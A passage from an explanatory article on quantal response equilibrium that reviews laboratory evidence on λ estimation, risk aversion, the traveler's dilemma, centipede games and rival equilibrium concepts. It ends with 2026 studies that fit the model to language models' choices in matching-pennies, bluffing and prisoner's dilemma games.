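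If play is exactly a QRE, both methods recover it. Play in the last four rounds was not a QRE, because the players chose Up and Left less than half the time each, even though Up paid more than Down and Left paid more than Right. No monotone response produces those choices. The full method fits the nearest QRE, which is the Nash equilibrium, while the quicker method estimates that the players choose at random, because they favoured the worse actions. Bland and Turocy show that this can happen however close play is to the Nash equilibrium.

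Small samples also make λ hard to estimate precisely. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each from the QRE of Ochs's game at λ = 1.5. The full method's estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17, and half fell outside the interval from 1.05 to 1.88. The quicker method gave a lower estimate in 86 of the 100 cases, and its estimates averaged 1.35.

### Why λ varies between games

Part of the variation comes from the units of payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey converted payoffs to 1982 cents to remove this effect, but large differences remained. Turocy gives their estimates as about 1.3 for Barry O'Neill's four-action zero-sum game and about 0.25 for Rapoport and Boebel's five-action game. An advantage of one cent therefore makes an action about 3.7 times as likely as the alternative in O'Neill's game, but only about 1.3 times as likely in Rapoport and Boebel's.

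Haile and colleagues note that when studies estimate λ separately for early and late rounds, the estimate changes as players learn. In Ochs's game, λ fell before it rose. Subjects also differ from one another, and people may judge payoffs relative to the size of the stakes.

These explanations are reasonable, but they weaken QRE as a forecasting tool, because predicting play in a new game requires a value of λ before seeing any data. Haile and colleagues cite a study by Camerer, Ho and Chong in which a fixed noise distribution predicted poorly across games, and an auction study in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally rejected a fixed distribution. It is safer to use QRE to predict the direction of a departure from Nash play than its size.

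### Own payoffs in the laboratory

In matching pennies, the theory usually predicts the correct direction in which play shifts when a payoff changes. Ochs ran his game with X = 1, 4 and 9, and subjects in Row's role played Up more often when X was higher. In 2001 Goeree and Holt reported larger shifts in a version that each subject played once. With symmetric payoffs of 80 and 40 cents, 48% of Row players chose the first action. When the experimenters raised one of its payoffs from 80 to 320, 96% chose it, and when they lowered the same payoff to 44, only 8% did. Nash equilibrium predicts 50% in all three games.

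A logit QRE with a common λ can't match these choices exactly, though. In the 320-cent game, 16% of Column players chose Left, so Row's first action had an expected payoff only 11 cents higher than the second. Row players chose it with odds of 24 to 1, which implies a λ of about 0.28 when payoffs are measured in cents. Column's better action had an expected payoff 37 cents higher than the other, but Column players chose it with odds of only about 5 to 1, which implies a λ of 0.045.

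McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber ran a larger test at Caltech, published in 2000. Each of eight groups of twelve subjects played two of four games like Ochs's, giving 16 data sets. In Game A, Row gets 90 cents if the players choose Up and Left and 10 cents if they choose Down and Right. Column gets 10 cents for either other combination. In Game D, the 90 cents becomes 40. Row played Up more than half the time in 15 of the data sets, and Column played Left more often than in the Nash equilibrium in all 16. Both departures are in the direction that QRE predicts.

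The other two games tested the effect of payoff size. Game B multiplies Column's payoffs in Game A by 4, and Game C multiplies Row's payoffs in Game B by 4. With λ fixed, the larger payoffs should have made players choose the better action more often, but they did not. On average across the groups, Up was better for Row by about 15 cents in Game B and 62 cents in Game C, yet Row played Up 63% of the time in Game B and 59% in Game C.

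### Risk aversion

In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) argued that QRE also needs to account for risk aversion. They designed a game in which QRE alone could not explain the players' choices. Payoffs are in cents, and Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

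Up and Left are safe, while Down and Right can pay a great deal or almost nothing. If players care only about average earnings, Column must play Right at least half the time in any monotone QRE. Suppose Column played Right less than half the time. Down would then be better for Row, so Row would play Down more than half the time. That would make Right better for Column, so Column would play Right more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

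The experimenters ran the game with six groups, 68 subjects in all, for ten rounds. Column players chose Right only 35% of the time, and less than half the time in every group. This contradicts every regular QRE with money as the payoff, whatever the formula for the noise.

The theory fits the data better with a curved utility function. Let the utility of x cents be x^(1−r), where r = 0 means indifference to risk. If the other player is equally likely to choose either action, the safe action pays 180 cents on average and the risky one 190. But at r = 0.44, the safe action gives an average utility of about 18.3 and the risky one 15.5. Goeree and colleagues estimated r = 0.44 in this game, 0.42 in Ochs's games and 0.43 in those of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. Curvature also explains why multiplying Row's payoffs had so little effect. The subjects in the new game also made separate choices between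 lotteries, which gave an estimate of r = 0.31.

The agreement between these estimates is impressive, because r could have compensated for a different error in each game. But r should have been zero in Ochs's data, because he had paid his subjects in lottery tickets, a procedure meant to remove the effect of risk attitudes. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed, but r may also reflect some other reason why people undervalue large payoffs. The noise estimates were much less stable than those of r, differing by a factor of 15 between the three data sets.

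### When Nash play is far away

QRE's best-known successes are in games where small errors reinforce one another. One is the traveler's dilemma, which Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt tested in 1999 with claims between 80 and 200 cents and six penalties for making the higher claim. The table compares average claims in later rounds with the logit QRE at a single λ of about 0.12, with payoffs measured in cents.

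| Penalty (cents) | Nash claim | Average claim | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 195 | 183 |
| 10 | 80 | 186 | 174 |
| 20 | 80 | 119 | 149 |
| 25 | 80 | 138 | 133 |
| 50 | 80 | 85 | 95 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 | 88 |

The theory fits poorly at a penalty of 20, where the average is lower than at 25, a pattern that no theory discussed here predicts. But with only one parameter, its prediction moves from near the top of the range to near the bottom, as the data do. Haile and colleagues themselves cite this experiment as a case where one distribution of noise explains how behaviour changes across treatments.

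Nash equilibrium also predicts play poorly in the centipede game, where the first player takes immediately in equilibrium. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-stage experiment of 1992, only 7% of first players did so, and the chance of taking rose at each stage, reaching about 75% at the last. In later experiments with potential payoffs of thousands of dollars, players took early more often, but still far from always, according to the 2018 primer.

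Generosity may lead some players to pass, since passing increases the total. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey removed this motive in 1996 with a version in which the total stays constant and only its division becomes more unequal. QRE fitted their data better than a learning model, and it reproduced the rise in taking from stage to stage. An exact best responder would never pass at the last stage, so any explanation has to include noise or some other motive.

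### Twelve games and five theories

Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura set up a broader contest in 2008. They had 864 subjects play twelve 2×2 games, each with a single, fully mixed Nash equilibrium, for 200 rounds. Besides Nash equilibrium and QRE, they tested three other concepts:

- In action-sampling equilibrium, players best-respond to a small sample of the other side's past actions.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, players try each action a few times and pick the one that earned more.
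- In impulse balance equilibrium, players feel a pull toward whichever action would have paid more last time, and losses count double.

In the data Bland and Turocy give for the first game, Row played Up with frequency 0.079 and Column played Left with frequency 0.690. The Nash equilibrium probabilities are 0.091 for Up and 0.909 for Left. In the best-fitting logit QRE, at λ = 1.23, they are about 0.04 and about 0.67. QRE is therefore much closer than Nash equilibrium for Column but further off for Row.

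Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash. In 2011, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree corrected errors in Selten and Chmura's calculations and found that Nash equilibrium still did clearly worst, but the other four performed about equally well. Using other experiments, they also found that much of impulse balance's success comes from its built-in loss aversion. When they added loss aversion to the other three non-Nash concepts, those did better than impulse balance.

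So the twelve games provide strong evidence against Nash equilibrium but almost none for QRE over its rivals. Several different mechanisms smooth the best response in similar ways, and they are hard to distinguish using 2×2 games.

### Direct tests

One can also test QRE without choosing a formula for the noise, by comparing games. Suppose that a player's shocks have the same distribution in two games with the same actions. Let the player's expected payoffs be u(a) in one and u′(a) in the other, and let the choice probabilities be P(a) and P′(a). In the first game, the player could have followed the rule that is best in the second. Since the player maximises expected payoff plus shock,

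Σ P(a)u(a) + S ≥ Σ P′(a)u(a) + S′,

where S and S′ are the average shocks that the two rules collect. Writing the same inequality for the second game and adding the two makes S and S′ cancel, which leaves

Σ [P(a) − P′(a)] · [u(a) − u′(a)] ≥ 0.

With two actions, this means a player must not choose an action less often when its advantage over the other grows. Row's play in Games B and C above breaks this rule, though the difference of four percentage points could be due to chance.

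Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum applied conditions of this kind to several matching pennies games in 2019. They rejected QRE for the pooled data, but for more than half of the individual subjects they could not reject it. A rejection could mean that people don't respond to payoffs as QRE assumes, or only that the noise in their choices or their attitude to risk differs between games.

Haile and colleagues propose a test that allows the noise to depend more freely on payoffs. If the experimenter removes one of a player's options and the payoffs from the others stay the same, none of the others should become less popular. With options 1, 2 and 3, the share choosing 3 must also satisfy

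1 + P(3 from all three) ≥ P(3 from 1 and 3) + P(3 from 2 and 3).

Removing an option usually changes how the opponents play, and with it the payoffs of the remaining options. The test therefore requires games where those payoffs stay the same, such as ones where the opponents' best choices don't depend on what the player does, or where the player moves first and the opponents see the move.

### Noise in beliefs

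QRE puts all the noise into choices and assumes that beliefs are correct. In Evan Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium, each player instead best-responds to a belief that varies at random around the truth. In matching pennies, Row plays Up whenever Row believes that p exceeds 1/6. If the true p is 0.25 and Row is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it, Row plays Up more than half the time. The own-payoff effect therefore follows without any errors in choice.

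Unlike QRE, noisy belief equilibrium predicts no change when all payoffs are multiplied by 4, because the threshold stays at 1/6. This is in line with Games B and C. But it predicts that nobody ever plays a dominated action, so everyone would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, whereas QRE allows some cooperation.

Experiments that ask subjects for their beliefs as well as their choices have found noise in both, along with systematic departures from the axioms of the two theories. A complete account therefore probably needs noisy choices, noisy beliefs, and players who differ in how far ahead they think.

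M equilibrium, which Goeree and Philippos Louis introduced in 2021, keeps only the assumption that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. Players' beliefs may be wrong as long as the errors don't change how the actions rank. The theory has no λ to estimate, and it predicts a set of choice frequencies and a set of beliefs instead of a single point. Data can still contradict it, but it doesn't predict which frequencies within the set will occur.

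### Language models as players

Two studies from 2026 fit QRE to AI systems. Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 one-shot decisions in Selten and Chmura's twelve games from six of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They compared logit QRE with their own correlated QRE, which allows dependence between the players' choices. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and fit, where lower values mean a closer fit.

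| Players | Data sets | Logit QRE | Correlated QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 12 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| AI and AI | 432 | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| Human and AI (constructed) | 144 | 0.089 | 0.100 |

Correlated QRE fits human play better than logit QRE, but it has four adjustable numbers in each of these games, and three are enough to describe any distribution over four outcomes. Both concepts were fitted to the same data used to judge them, so extra flexibility could only help. A version of correlated QRE with one adjustable number is a fairer comparison, and its divergence from human play is 0.007, still lower than logit QRE's.

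Logit QRE and correlated QRE both fit AI play badly, and this matters more than the small advantage of correlated QRE. Logit QRE is about 26 times further from AI play than from human play. Correlated QRE's advantage probably doesn't reflect coordination, since the AI models chose once, separately and without any signal to coordinate on.

Zhao and colleagues constructed the mixed data sets by multiplying human choice frequencies by AI choice frequencies, so no person played against an AI in this study. This method makes the choices independent, which favours logit QRE, and it can't show how people behave when they know their opponent is a machine. In the larger two-player games that only AI models played, correlated QRE did better in 111 of 147 pairings and logit QRE did better in 24.

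*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) used λ to compare language models. In its main game, each of two players privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have at least that number, and decides which claims to challenge. The estimates of λ were 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.85 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.62 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

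The λ estimates are not a reliable ranking of the models' rationality. They were calculated with payoffs from an earlier, incorrect description of the game, and with beliefs from a fixed updating rule instead of an equilibrium. A language model's λ also mixes its preferences with the randomness of its text sampling, which has the same mathematical form as the randomness in logit QRE. A single bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any version of QRE that the researchers tried.

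In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, about 90% of the models' valid responses were cooperative, even though the estimates of λ were practically zero, which would normally mean random play. The models consistently chose the action that was worse under the assumed payoffs, and no λ ≥ 0 can represent that.

In this study, a limit on response length had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. This affected 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves in the claiming game, and the researchers withdrew their earlier conclusions about that model. Rewording the instructions in more formal language, with the same incentives, raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate with low numbers from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. In QRE, choices depend only on payoffs, so the theory can fit either of GPT-4o-mini's rates but can't explain the change.
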